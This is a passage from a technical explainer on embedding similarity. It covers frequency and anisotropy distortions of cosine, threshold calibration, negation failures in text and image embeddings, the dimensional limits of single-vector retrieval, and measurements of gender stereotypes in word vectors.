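Word frequency also distorts the cosine. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) tested BERT on 5,423 pairs of sentences that share a word. Experts had labelled whether the word has the same meaning in both sentences. For example, they labelled "avoid" as having the same meaning in "I try to avoid the company of gamblers" and "We avoided the ball". Zhou and colleagues predicted "same meaning" when the cosine between the word's two vectors was above a tuned threshold of 0.8, and were right 66 percent of the time.

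The errors depended on word frequency. Among the most frequent tenth of the examples, people judged that 54 percent had the same meaning, but the cosine test classified only 25 percent that way. Frequency lowered the cosine even when Zhou and colleagues looked only at pairs with the same meaning and controlled for the number of senses, so the effect occurs not only because frequent words have more senses.

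"Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity for High Frequency Words" suggests that BERT spreads the uses of a frequent word over a larger region. For each of 39,621 words, the paper took ten sentences from Wikipedia and measured the radius of the smallest ball containing all ten of the word's hidden states. The radius correlated at 0.62 with the logarithm of the word's frequency. The paper proves that a larger region can make cosine underestimate the similarity between words, but only in two dimensions, and this argument doesn't explain why a frequent word is less similar to itself across sentences.

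Word frequency comes from the training text, so this distortion is a source-text bias as well as a geometric fault. Zhou and colleagues note that countries with larger economies tend to be named more often, so the distortion could differ between rich and poor countries. Simply adding frequency to the formula doesn't remove it. On a second dataset, cosine alone explained 44.3 percent of the variation in human similarity ratings, and cosine with frequency explained 44.6 percent.

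### When cosine is the best simple measure

If a few large coordinates distort the cosine, a measure that gives them less weight should do better. In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, Parupudi (2026) compared 19 simple measures on 19 models, using seven collections of sentence pairs with human labels. For each model, he calculated the share of the embeddings' total variance in the most variable coordinate. He calls a model crowded if this share is above 1 percent, as it was for nine of the models.

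On the ten other models, cosine scores had an average rank correlation of 0.602 with the human labels, and the best alternative improved this by only 0.001. On the crowded models, the correlation was 0.324, and the best alternative improved it by 0.055. The most successful alternative compares the rank order of the coordinates in two embeddings, so a giant coordinate counts only as the largest, however large it is. Even with this improvement, the crowded models scored far below the others, so a developer's choice of model matters much more than the choice of measure.

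The share of variance in the top coordinate predicted the size of the improvement, with a rank correlation of 0.86. To test whether crowding was the cause, Parupudi removed the ten directions with the most variance. On the crowded models, this raised cosine's score from 0.324 to 0.417 and eliminated 87 percent of the alternatives' advantage, whereas removing ten random directions eliminated only 10 percent. This is good evidence that crowding was the cause, although the removed directions may also have contained other information.

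Most of the crowded models were plain language models, and most of the well-spread ones had undergone contrastive training. Parupudi argues that the geometry matters more than the training, because E5-Mistral is crowded despite its contrastive training, while multilingual BERT is well spread without any. The second example depends on the cutoff he chose. The top coordinate holds 0.5 percent of the variance in multilingual BERT and 1.5 percent in ordinary BERT, and the two models have almost the same IsoScore, a broader measure of how evenly embeddings fill a space.

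*Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Ai, 2026) reports a different result for a measure called recos, which consistently matched human judgements better than cosine did on 11 models, including general-purpose text-embedding models. Recos divides the dot product by the largest value it could reach if the two vectors' coordinates were rearranged, so two vectors score 1 when their coordinates are in the same order. Parupudi didn't test recos, and the two results are compatible if recos's advantage over cosine is very small on well-spread models.

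Even in models whose vectors are well spread, cosine similarity performs poorly when two sentences use the same words but differ in meaning. On two tests with yes-or-no labels, these models averaged 0.593 on pairs of Quora questions but only 0.236 on PAWS, which includes sentences with reordered words. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" share every word and a topic, so a measure that mainly detects overlap would rate them as too similar.

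Among current systems, the rescaling problem mainly affects recommender systems and search models trained only on dot products. Dominant dimensions mainly affect people who use a language model's hidden states directly to avoid training a separate text-embedding model. Parupudi found this problem in models including Qwen2.5 and Mistral-7B. Most text-embedding models made for comparing texts avoid both faults. The models Parupudi tested date from 2024 or earlier, so a developer using a newer one should check it by calculating the variance of each coordinate across a sample of embeddings.

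### Why a threshold doesn't carry over

A model can rank pairs well and still give unrelated texts high scores. Random pairs have an average cosine of 0.02 in all-MiniLM-L6 and 0.70 in E5-large, although Parupudi counts both as well spread. The contrastive loss allows this because it depends only on differences between scores. Adding a constant $k$ to every cosine changes nothing:

$$\frac{e^{(\cos(q,d^{+})+k)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{(\cos(q,d_j)+k)/\tau}} = \frac{e^{\cos(q,d^{+})/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(q,d_j)/\tau}}$$

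When the temperature $\tau$ is small, a small difference in cosine similarity is enough to make one passage's term in the training loss much larger than another's. E5 was trained with $\tau = 0.01$, so a passage whose cosine is 0.05 higher has a term about 150 times as large. At $\tau = 0.1$, the term would be only about 1.6 times as large. Pushing unrelated texts far apart therefore does little to reduce E5's training loss.

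Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, measured the consequences for six text-embedding models, using 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. On a scale rescaled to run from 0 to 1, people rated 24.5 percent of the pairs at least 0.8. The models ranked the pairs about equally well, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.86, but the effect of a cosine threshold of 0.8 varied widely from model to model. The table shows the results for four of the models.

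| Model | Pairs accepted at 0.8 | Accepted pairs that people rated at least 0.8 | The same share after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet | 17.5% | 73.4% | 80.3% |
| bge-base | 41.8% | 52.3% | 84.9% |
| e5-base | 82.6% | 29.6% | 84.7% |
| gte-base | 84.5% | 29.0% | 82.8% |

Oda and colleagues' cut-off of 0.8 for near-duplicate questions would be fairly strict with all-mpnet, but with gte-base it would merge many questions that merely have something in common.

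The last column shows the effect of calibration. For each model, Tacheny used another 5,749 rated pairs to fit a curve that converts the cosine $s$ into an estimate of the human rating:

$$g(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}}$$

Calibration doesn't require recomputing the embeddings. Because the fitted curve always rises, calibration keeps the pairs in the same order, even where that order is wrong. Any two of the six models gave opposite orders for between 8 and 15 percent of comparisons between pairs, and calibration doesn't change this.

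The converted scores depend on the ratings used to fit the curve. On two other datasets, where people had rated how related sentences were, the calibrated scores were generally too low. On one of these datasets, calibration raised the average error for all-mpnet from 0.04 to 0.11. Calibration still brought the six models' scores much closer to each other, so the models could be compared even where their scores didn't match the human ratings. Tacheny recommends fitting the curve to ratings that match the intended use.

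*An Approach for Embedding-Guided Function Reuse Detection in Embedded C Software* (2026) sets a similarity threshold for each model without human ratings. A program tries 200 thresholds and counts the pairs of functions that pass both the threshold and four compatibility checks. It keeps the highest threshold that doesn't reduce this count. The resulting thresholds differed between models by a factor of 1.73.

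A threshold tuned for one model can still lead to many errors. Some chatbot services save money by storing answers and reusing them when a new question has a similar enough embedding. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) cites a finding from one such system, vCache, that the similarity scores of correct and incorrect matches overlap heavily. Raising the threshold would then discard more correct matches, and lowering it would give more users the answer to a different question. A language model could check each match before the service reuses the answer, but this adds delay and an extra model call to many requests, which removes much of the benefit of storing answers.

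## Negation and combined conditions in similarity search

A similarity threshold does not help when the wrong text scores higher than the right one. This often happens with negation, because a text-embedding model may place a sentence closer to its negation than to a paraphrase.

### Why opposites have similar embeddings

People say "hot" and "cold" about the same things, so the two words share most of their contexts. An invented table of counts shows the effect:

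| | weather | water | oven | freezer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 6 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| cold | 6 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| scorching | 6 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The cosine between "hot" and "cold" is 72/81, or 0.89, while the cosine between "hot" and "scorching" is 0.75. Static word vectors inherit this pattern from the counts, which is why Summers Stay found "dangerous" among the neighbours of "safe".

A text-embedding model could learn what "not" does, because its hidden states depend on the whole sentence, but contrastive training does little to teach it. The other texts in a batch are usually about something else, so the model can match a text to its pair by subject alone. The word "not" affects the loss significantly only if the batch contains both a sentence and its negation, which seldom happens unless developers arrange it.

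*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) compares "Global warming is real" with three other sentences. The table gives the cosine similarities from MPNet, a popular text-embedding model, before and after retraining on examples of negation.

| Compared with "Global warming is real" | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A flat denial (it is a hoax) | 0.81 | 0.39 |
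| A hedged doubt (the evidence is too weak to claim it) | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| An emphatic endorsement (it is beyond doubt) | 0.78 | 0.85 |

Before retraining, MPNet scored the hoax sentence, a flat denial of the claim, highest of the three. Someone using the model to collect statements in support of the claim would have got this sentence first.

### Measuring and treating it in text-embedding models

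Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested eight general-purpose text-embedding models and two older ones on a standard collection of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. A program negated the first sentence of each pair, turning "The horse is white" into "The horse is not white". Cao then checked whether each model placed the original sentence closer to its negation or to the other sentence in the pair.

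When people had rated the pair as very dissimilar (0 to 0.2 on a scale up to 1), the negation was closer than the other sentence in 99.27 percent of cases. This is partly desirable, since "The horse is not white" is at least about the horse's colour, while the other sentence may have been about something else. The results for near-paraphrases, rated 0.8 or higher, are better evidence of a fault. The negation was still closer for about 23 percent of those pairs, and for about half of the pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8.

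In one of the failures, the gte-base model gave "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" a higher cosine similarity to its own negation (0.94) than to "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" (0.82), even though people rated the latter pair 0.96 for similarity.

Cao assumes that the embeddings do contain information about negation, but that other information outweighs it. His remedy gives more weight to the coordinates that help. For a sentence $T$, a paraphrase $P$ and a negation $N$, coordinate $k$ contributes

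$$v_k = \frac{T_k P_k}{|T|\,|P|} - \frac{T_k N_k}{|T|\,|N|}$$

to the gap between the two cosines. Cao averages this over many examples, rescales the averages so that the largest is 1, and sets the weights to

$$w_k = \frac{e^{a \bar{v}_k}}{\sum_j e^{a \bar{v}_j}}$$

where $a$ controls how strongly the weights favour negation. An invented case shows how this can work. Let $T$ be (3, 0, 1), $P$ be (2, 2, 1) and $N$ be (3, 0, −1), so that only the third coordinate records whether the sentence affirms or denies. The negation then scores 0.80 and the paraphrase 0.74. Doubling the third coordinate everywhere leaves the paraphrase at 0.80 and brings the negation down to 0.38. (This is the same stretching of axes that makes cosines arbitrary in some recommender systems, used here on purpose.)

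Cao reports significant improvements on both simple and complex tests of negation. The method doesn't change the model, and other tasks keep the unweighted embeddings, so their results aren't affected. But users' queries aren't labelled as depending on negation, so a search engine needs a way to detect which ones need the new weights.

Truong and colleagues changed the model instead. They had GPT-3.5 write four negated and two hedged versions of each of about 31,000 sentences, using several kinds of negation ("is not flying", "no plane", "is grounded"). They combined these into 248,000 training triples, each with an original sentence, a hedged version to be placed close to it and a negated version to be placed farther away. The table shows the results for MPNet.

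| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| NevIR (search with negated queries) | 8.1 | 40.6 |
| ExcluIR (search with exclusions) | 69.3 | 73.1 |
| Altered biomedical statements | 16.2 | 47.3 |
| Ordinary search | 43.1 | 35.8 |
| Ordinary clustering | 43.7 | 36.9 |
| Ordinary classification | 65.1 | 69.7 |
| Average of 56 ordinary test sets | 58.8 | 57.1 |

Each test in the NevIR benchmark has two queries that differ in negation and two documents, one relevant to each query. A model gets credit only if it ranks the documents correctly for both queries, so random guessing would score 25%. MPNet scored lower because its embeddings of the two queries were so similar that it usually ranked the same document first for both, which is wrong for one of them. Even the retrained model fails on most pairs.

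The overall average hardly changed, but scores on ordinary search fell by seven points, a serious loss for anyone using the model for search, since most queries contain no negation. More triples brought larger gains on negation and larger losses elsewhere, and Truong and colleagues put the best balance at about 150,000. Another drawback is that the triples pair "I will probably go to school" with "I will go to school", so training moves the vectors for hedged and unhedged claims closer together. That helps separate both from the denial, but it wouldn't help a reader who needs to tell an established hazard from a suspected one.

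### Whether the embedding or the score is at fault

Researchers disagree about why the "not" has so little effect. The most detailed work concerns models such as CLIP, which embed pictures and captions in one space and are used to find images by description. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduced NegBench, a benchmark that includes multiple-choice questions with four captions per photograph. On one set of photographs, CLIP was right 82 percent of the time when the correct caption named things in the picture, but only 3 percent when it said that something was absent. Guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. The wrong captions often say that something visible in the photograph is absent, and a model that matches the nouns and ignores the "not" will choose them. Larger versions of CLIP did no better.

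Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Logic*, tested whether CLIP's text embeddings lack the negation or contain it without effect. They split the embedding $t$ of a query into a part that lies along the embeddings of the plain concepts ("a dog") and a remainder at right angles to them. Then they amplified the remainder:

$$t_\lambda = t_{\text{concepts}} + \lambda\, t_{\text{rest}}$$

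With $\lambda = 1$ this is the ordinary embedding, which scored an image without the object above an image with it only 12 percent of the time for queries of the form "no dog". Raising $\lambda$ increased this to about 66 percent, so the remainder must contain some usable information about negation, although the concept part normally overwhelms it.

For "neither A nor B", however, ranking by the remainder alone placed a correct image above an incorrect one only 17 percent of the time. Amplifying the remainder couldn't help because the embedding itself points the wrong way in this case.

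Alshehri and colleagues mostly blame the similarity score, which behaves roughly like an average of the evidence for each concept, whatever word joins them. Changing "and" to "or" affected the ranking of images about as little as a trivial rewording did. They also tested five versions of CLIP that other researchers had retrained to handle negation or word order better, and the best one gave the top rank to an image without the negated object only 19 percent of the time.

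The score is only partly responsible for this failure. CLIP's plain query for an object ranked images with the object above images without it 88 percent of the time. Flipping every sign in that query's embedding would reverse the ranking, so the same dot product would put images without the object first 88 percent of the time. The score can therefore handle simple negation if the text encoder produces the right vector, but so far the encoders haven't produced it.

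Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Know-Thy-Not*, make a stronger claim, that a single text embedding can ignore a concept but can't reject it. Suppose two images of a cat differ only in that the second also contains a dog. Let $\alpha$ be the size of the dog component in the second image, and $\beta$ the dog component of the query "a cat without a dog". Then

$$\text{score(cat only)} - \text{score(cat and dog)} = -\alpha\beta$$

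Kim and colleagues assume that $\alpha$ is never negative, because a picture either shows a dog or doesn't, and neither case calls for a negative value. The cat-only image ranks first only if $\beta$ is below zero. But the images that match this query contain no dogs, so pulling the query towards them can lower $\beta$ to zero at most.

Nothing in this argument makes a negative $\beta$ impossible. With cat as the first coordinate and dog as the second, the query (1, −1) scores 1 for an image at (1, 0) and 0 for one at (1, 1). The theorem is about training, and it covers only half of contrastive training, the half that pulls matching pairs together. The other half pushes the query away from the rest of the batch. If $p_j$ is the share of image $j$ in the loss's denominator and $\alpha_j$ its dog component, the slope of the loss with respect to $\beta$ is proportional to

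$$-\alpha_{\text{own}} + \sum_j p_j \alpha_j$$

The first term is zero for an image without a dog, and the second is positive whenever the batch contains a dog, so training should lower $\beta$ below zero. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't cover deliberately chosen negative examples, and argue that these would teach the model a general shift for negation without teaching it to reject the particular concept. A simpler reason for the failure may be that captions rarely mention what a picture lacks, so the word "dog" nearly always appears with a picture of a dog.

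The two images also can't differ in the dog component alone, because CLIP scales every embedding to length 1. The image at (1, 1) becomes (0.71, 0.71), and a query at (1, 0), which merely ignores dogs, scores 1 for the cat-only image and 0.71 for the other. Ignoring a concept can therefore help somewhat, which is consistent with Kim and colleagues' measurements. Their test uses 950 pairs of objects. For each pair, every image contains the wanted object and some also contain the unwanted one. The scores are mean average precision, which is 100 when every correct image ranks above every incorrect one.

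| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| CLIP | 63.2 |
| NegationCLIP (retrained on negated captions) | 72.9 |
| Embedding correction | 73.2 |
| Know-Thy-Not | 82.8 |

Embedding correction, an earlier method by Aggarwal and colleagues, removes the unwanted concept from the query by subtracting the query's component along that concept's embedding $e$. Know-Thy-Not does the same and then also checks each image for the unwanted object, taking off a penalty if it seems to be there. A penalty simply proportional to the image's dog score would still amount to a single query vector, since

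$$\tilde{t}\cdot i - w\,(e \cdot i) = (\tilde{t} - w e)\cdot i$$

where $\tilde{t}$ is the corrected query and $i$ the image. Know-Thy-Not goes beyond this by using a soft threshold that varies from image to image. The extra 9.6 points are good evidence that checking the image helps, but they come from a comparison with a query whose dog component is zero, not with the best query that has a negative one.

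The two groups disagree about the cause, but their remedies are similar. Both score the concepts separately and handle the "not" outside the embedding, without retraining. Here too, retraining on negated captions had a drawback. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, training CLIP on Alhamoud and colleagues' captions raised its score on multiple-choice questions about one set of photographs from 24.4 to 54.4 percent, but lowered its success rate at finding the right image for an ordinary caption from 65.3 to 54.9 percent.

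### Three documents on a line

The word "and" also causes trouble. For "A and B", Alshehri and colleagues found that images with both objects had the highest average score for only 60 percent of pairs. Embeddings might also fail on combined conditions for a purely geometric reason, however they are trained.

If documents A, B and C are represented by the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and a query is also a single number, no query can return A and C as its top two results. When the system ranks documents by dot product, a positive query returns C and B, and a negative query returns A and B. When it ranks them by distance, no query can be closer to both A and C than to B, because B lies between them. With a second dimension, the documents can form a triangle, which allows a query to return A and C together.

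Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, generalised this. Record which documents each query should return in a table with +1 for relevant and −1 for irrelevant. The dot products between queries and documents also form a table, and if the embeddings have $d$ dimensions, that table has a rank of at most $d$ (the rank is the number of independent rows). The sign rank of the relevance table $M$ is the lowest rank of any table of real numbers whose entries have the same signs as those of $M$. Weller and colleagues proved that the smallest dimension $d$ that puts the relevant documents first for every query satisfies

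$$\text{signrank}(M) - 1 \;\le\; d \;\le\; \text{signrank}(M)$$

The upper limit holds because a table with the right signs already separates the documents at a threshold of zero. The lower limit is one less because each query may have its own threshold, and subtracting these thresholds from the scores adds at most one to the rank. The sign rank for the three documents and their three pairs is 2, so the theorem leaves one or two dimensions as the possible minimum. One is too few because the documents cannot be arranged on a line to return all three pairs.

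Some tables have an arbitrarily high sign rank, so embeddings of any given dimension fail on some set of queries. But a table with a query for every possible combination of $k$ documents has a sign rank that doesn't keep growing with the number of documents. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026), citing earlier mathematicians, gives the sign rank as $2k+1$ once there are at least $3k+1$ documents. For pairs, it is 5, so at least four dimensions are necessary.

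Four are also enough, for any number of documents. The trick uses the moment curve, which *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) traces to a classical construction by Gale. Give each document its own number $t$ and the embedding $(t, t^2, t^3, t^4)$. To retrieve documents 2 and 5, take the polynomial

$$-(t-2)^2(t-5)^2 = 140t - 69t^2 + 14t^3 - t^4 - 100$$

It is zero at 2 and 5 and negative everywhere else. The constant −100 is the same for every document, so dropping it doesn't change the ranking, and the query is (140, −69, 14, −1). Documents 1 to 6 score 84, 100, 96, 96, 100 and 84. The same method works for any other pair and with a million documents.

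A search engine could not work this way in practice, because the gaps in score become tiny compared with the size of the numbers. Bangachev and colleagues measure this by the margin $m$. With all embeddings scaled to length 1, relevant documents must score at least $m$ above a threshold and the others at least $m$ below it. A similar construction in $2k+1$ dimensions guarantees a margin of slightly more than $(2n)^{-2k}(2k)^{-1/4}$ for $n$ documents. For pairs ($k=2$) from 50,000 documents, this is about $7 \times 10^{-21}$, which is far too small for ordinary 32-bit numbers, with their seven or so significant digits, to separate the scores reliably.

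Weller and colleagues moved the sign-rank proof to an appendix in a later version, noting that it assumes no margin. The newer bound includes one:

$$d \ge \frac{\log \binom{n}{k}}{\log(1 + 1/m)}$$

For pairs from 50,000 documents and a comfortable margin of 0.1, this requires at least nine dimensions. Current models have several hundred to several thousand, well above this bound. Bangachev and colleagues also showed that, up to a constant factor, $k \log(n/k)$ dimensions are both necessary and sufficient for the best possible margin. For pairs, going from 50,000 documents to 50 billion multiplies this number by only 2.4.

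### How far an optimiser gets

Weller and colleagues also looked for the limit by experiment. Instead of embedding text, they used a program to adjust the query and document embeddings directly, using the correct answers, until every pair of documents ranked highest for its query. Then they added documents until the program failed. In 4 dimensions it failed at about 10 documents, in 12 at about 47 and in 45 at about 626. A cubic curve fits these results closely, and extending it gives limits of about 500,000 documents for 512 dimensions, 4 million for 1,024 and 250 million for 4,096. They conclude that even the largest embeddings can't represent all combinations of documents at the scale of the web.

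The extrapolation is shaky because it extends a curve fitted to at most 45 dimensions about ninety times further. The polynomial trick also shows that the failure at 10 documents in 4 dimensions came from the program and its limited precision. Bangachev and colleagues' theorem implies that the number of documents can grow exponentially with the dimension, much faster than a cubic. Bangachev and colleagues also succeeded in far fewer dimensions with a different loss, which scores each query-document pair separately instead of comparing documents with one another. Weller and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the choice of loss raises open questions about what models can learn.

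### The LIMIT test

To test real models, Weller and colleagues created the LIMIT dataset. It has 50,000 short documents, each listing things that an invented person likes, and 1,000 queries such as "Who likes quokkas?". Exactly two documents answer each query. The answers all come from the same 46 documents, which form 1,035 possible pairs, so the queries cover nearly every pair.

The table gives the share of correct documents among the first 2 and the first 100 results.

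| System | First 2 | First 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Promptriever (4,096 dimensions) | 3.0% | 18.9% |
| GritLM (4,096) | 2.4% | 12.9% |
| Gemini Embedding (3,072) | 1.6% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3 Embedding (4,096) | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (many vectors per text) | 23.1% | 54.8% |
| BM25 (keywords) | 85.7% | 93.6% |

GTE-ModernColBERT keeps a vector for every token. For each token of the query it finds the best match in the document, and it adds up those scores:

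$$\text{score}(q,d) = \sum_i \max_j\; q_i \cdot d_j$$

"Quokkas" in the query can therefore match "quokkas" in the document directly, without competing with the dozens of other things the person likes. BM25 works well on LIMIT because the query and the document use the same word. Weller and colleagues don't expect it to work as well on tasks where the two have no words in common.

The single-vector scores are surprisingly low for such an easy task, and Weller and colleagues attribute them to the number of document combinations the queries require. When they rebuilt the dataset so that the queries required fewer overlapping pairs, the share of correct documents in GritLM's first 100 results rose by about 50 percentage points.

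But a shortage of dimensions can't explain the poor results. Twelve dimensions were enough to retrieve every pair of the 46 documents when the program could adjust the embeddings freely. When Weller and colleagues trained an ordinary model on the test queries, a 32-dimension version put 98.4 percent of the correct documents in the first ten results. After training on similar queries about other things, the best version reached only 2.8 percent.

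A rough calculation supports the same conclusion. Suppose each item that people might like has a random vector of length 1 in 4,096 dimensions, and each person's vector is the sum of the vectors for the 50 items they like. A query for "quokkas" then scores about 1 for a person who likes them. For everyone else, the scores scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{50}/\sqrt{4096} \approx 0.11$, so the highest among 50,000 people would be around 0.45. Random vectors, which carry no information about meaning, would therefore solve LIMIT with a single vector per document.

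### Room in the space and ability to use it

Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, separated the two explanations on 20 datasets, including LIMIT. They kept the document embeddings fixed and, for each query, used a program to search for a vector that would rank the correct documents first. On nearly all the datasets, the vectors it found retrieved at least 95 percent of the correct documents, even with DistilBERT, a small older model. The models' own query embeddings rarely retrieved more than half, and often retrieved less than a quarter.

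This ceiling is very generous, because the program knew the answers. For two documents $a$ and $b$ with embeddings of length 1, the query $a + b$ already works unless some third document $c$ has

$$a \cdot c + b \cdot c \;\ge\; 1 + a \cdot b$$

which is uncommon when documents are well spread out. That such a vector exists doesn't mean that a model could work it out from the words of the query. Still, Wikum and colleagues do show that the documents' geometry is seldom what holds search back.

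In retraining experiments on LIMIT, a single-vector Qwen3 model learned the training queries perfectly but found only 6.8 percent of the correct documents for new queries, although every one of those documents had been a correct answer during training. GTE-ModernColBERT, retrained in the same way, found 99.8 percent. These results suggest that a system that matches words individually learns a rule that carries over to new words, while the single-vector model memorises which pair of documents answers each query.

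Wikum and colleagues also prove that a rule can be impractical to learn even if a small network could represent it. In their constructed task, the right documents depend on whether certain sets of keywords occur an odd or even number of times, so changing one word can change the whole answer. Any method that learns from averages over the data, as common forms of training do, would need exponentially many steps to find the rule. Search queries rarely depend on whether a count is odd or even. The closest case in ordinary language may be double negation, where a second "not" cancels the first.

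### Searching for a prohibition

Suppose a maintenance robot searches a plant's manual before acting, and the manual contains the instruction "Do not open valve 4 while the pump is running". If the robot's query is whether it may open valve 4 while the pump is running, a search engine that ignores "not" does little harm. The instruction is about the subject of the query, so it should rank near the top, and a language model that reads it can correctly answer no.

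The search is much less dependable when the prohibition is what the user wants to find. A query for "things I must not do while the pump is running" will also return instructions for things to do during that time, and if there are many of those, they may push the prohibition off the list. The robot then gets a list of permitted actions with no sign that a prohibition is missing. Alhamoud and colleagues give a similar example, in which a safety inspector searches a collection of images for "construction sites with no barriers". A model that ignores the "no" returns sites with barriers, and the inspector could easily conclude that none of the sites lack them.

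Comparing embeddings without reading the texts is even riskier. If a program approved any plan with a similarity score above 0.8 to an instruction in the manual, it would probably approve "open valve 4 while the pump is running", because that plan closely resembles the sentence that forbids it. Blocking plans that resemble a prohibition would stop this one, but it would probably also stop a plan to keep valve 4 closed.

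Combined conditions make the search even harder. An operator might want the prohibitions that apply to contractors on night shifts in one building. A common approach is to fetch many passages by similarity and have a language model read them. Weller and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 relevant LIMIT documents and all 1,000 queries at once, and it answered every query correctly. But a language model can read only the passages the search retrieves. On the full LIMIT dataset, the best single-vector model missed about four fifths of the correct documents even when it fetched 100.

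If the manual is short, the operator could skip the similarity search and have the model read all of it. For a longer manual, someone could label each instruction as a requirement, a permission or a prohibition when adding it to the database, and record whom it applies to and when. The system could then use exact label matches to select the prohibitions for contractors, and use embeddings only to find the ones about valves.

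## Gender stereotypes in word vectors and attempts to remove them

Search engines that use word vectors can also treat people differently because of their names. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) give the example of a search for a computer science PhD student at Carnegie Mellon University, where the directory had 127 student pages that differed only in the names. Word vectors could help such a search by connecting "graduate research assistant" with "phd student". But in the vectors they studied, computing terms were closer to male names than to female ones, so a search engine that used them would tend to rank John's page above Mary's.

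The search is hypothetical, but the vectors were real and popular. They were 300-dimensional word2vec vectors trained on Google News.

### A gender direction

To measure how far a word leans towards one gender, Bolukbasi and colleagues needed a direction that stands for gender. They took ten pairs of words, including "she" and "he", "daughter" and "son", and "Mary" and "John", and calculated the difference between the vectors in each pair. They didn't rely on "woman" and "man" alone because "man" can also mean people in general, or be a verb, as in "man the station". The ten differences weren't parallel, but SVD found one direction that accounted for most of the variation in them.

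Call this direction $g$, scaled to length 1 and pointing towards the female words. Bolukbasi and colleagues also scaled every word vector to length 1, so the lean of a word $w$ is just a dot product:

$$w \cdot g = \cos(w, g)$$

They placed occupations on a simpler version of this scale, the line from "he" to "she". The occupations furthest toward "she" were homemaker, nurse, receptionist and librarian, and those furthest toward "he" were maestro, skipper, protege and philosopher. Crowdworkers in the United States rated how stereotyped each occupation was, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the positions on the line. GloVe vectors trained on web pages put the occupations in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.81 between the two sets of positions.

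Counting phrases would have given a different result. "Male nurse" is several times more common in text than "female nurse", because writers tend to mention a nurse's gender when it is unexpected. The same reporting bias kept word2vec from learning the colour of strawberries. Yet the vector for "nurse" is closer to female words than to male ones, presumably because it depends on all the other words that appear near both "nurse" and words for women. So word vectors can sometimes recover an assumption that writers leave unstated.

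### The programmer and the homemaker

The paper is best known for the analogy in its title. The usual arithmetic completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to..." with "homemaker", and "father is to doctor as mother is to..." with "nurse".

Bolukbasi and colleagues then had a program look for analogies by itself. It scored every pair of words $x$ and $y$ by how nearly their difference ran parallel to the difference between "she" and "he":

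$$S(x,y) = \cos(\text{she} - \text{he},\; x - y) \quad \text{if } |x - y| \le 1$$

Word pairs whose vectors were more than 1 apart scored zero, which excluded words with little in common. Ten crowdworkers judged each of the 150 analogies the program produced. At least half of them considered 72 appropriate, such as queen and king, and 29 stereotyped, such as sewing and carpentry or nurse and surgeon.

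Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2020) replied in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, whose subtitle is "Man is to doctor as woman is to doctor". The rule against repeating a word from the question rules out that answer, as it ruled out "computer programmer" in the famous example. "Homemaker" was only the best match among the remaining words, and the analogy doesn't show how far behind "computer programmer" it was.

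The pair-finding program has the same limitation for a different reason. If $x$ and $y$ are both "doctor", their difference is zero and has no direction, so the formula gives no score. The program can therefore only find pairs in which women and men get different words. It would also list its best candidates even in a space with few stereotypes.

The objection doesn't affect the ranking of occupations, which involves no search for a fourth word and excludes no answers. "Homemaker" is still at the female end of that ranking. The ranking is less memorable than the analogy, but it is much better evidence of stereotypes.

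### An association test borrowed from psychology

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, adapted the Implicit Association Test instead of using analogies or a gender direction. In the original test, psychologists time people as they sort words into paired categories. People generally respond faster when they associate the paired concepts with each other, such as flowers and pleasant words.

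Their version, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), replaces response times with cosine similarities. Take two sets of target words, $X$ and $Y$, such as male and female names, and two sets of attribute words, $A$ and $B$, such as career and family words. The score of a single word is its average similarity to $A$ minus its average similarity to $B$:

$$s(w,A,B) = \operatorname{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(w,a) - \operatorname{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(w,b)$$

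If "John" has an average cosine of 0.25 with the career words and 0.20 with the family words, its score is 0.05. The effect size compares the average scores of the two target sets and divides by the standard deviation of all the scores:

$$d = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x \in X} s(x,A,B) - \operatorname{mean}_{y \in Y} s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname{std}_{w \in X \cup Y}\, s(w,A,B)}$$

The test checks whether chance could explain a result by regrouping the target words and counting how often the difference comes out larger. Caliskan and colleagues applied it to GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion words of web text, using word lists from earlier studies of people. The table gives four of their results.

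| Association tested | People | GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers (against insects) with pleasant words | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| European American (against African American) names with pleasant words | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male (against female) names with career rather than family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Maths (against arts) with male terms | 0.82 | 1.06 |

Every association Caliskan and colleagues tested came out in the same direction as in people. They warn that the sizes in the two columns aren't comparable, because the "subjects" in their test are words. The sizes therefore don't show that GloVe is more than twice as prejudiced as people about careers.

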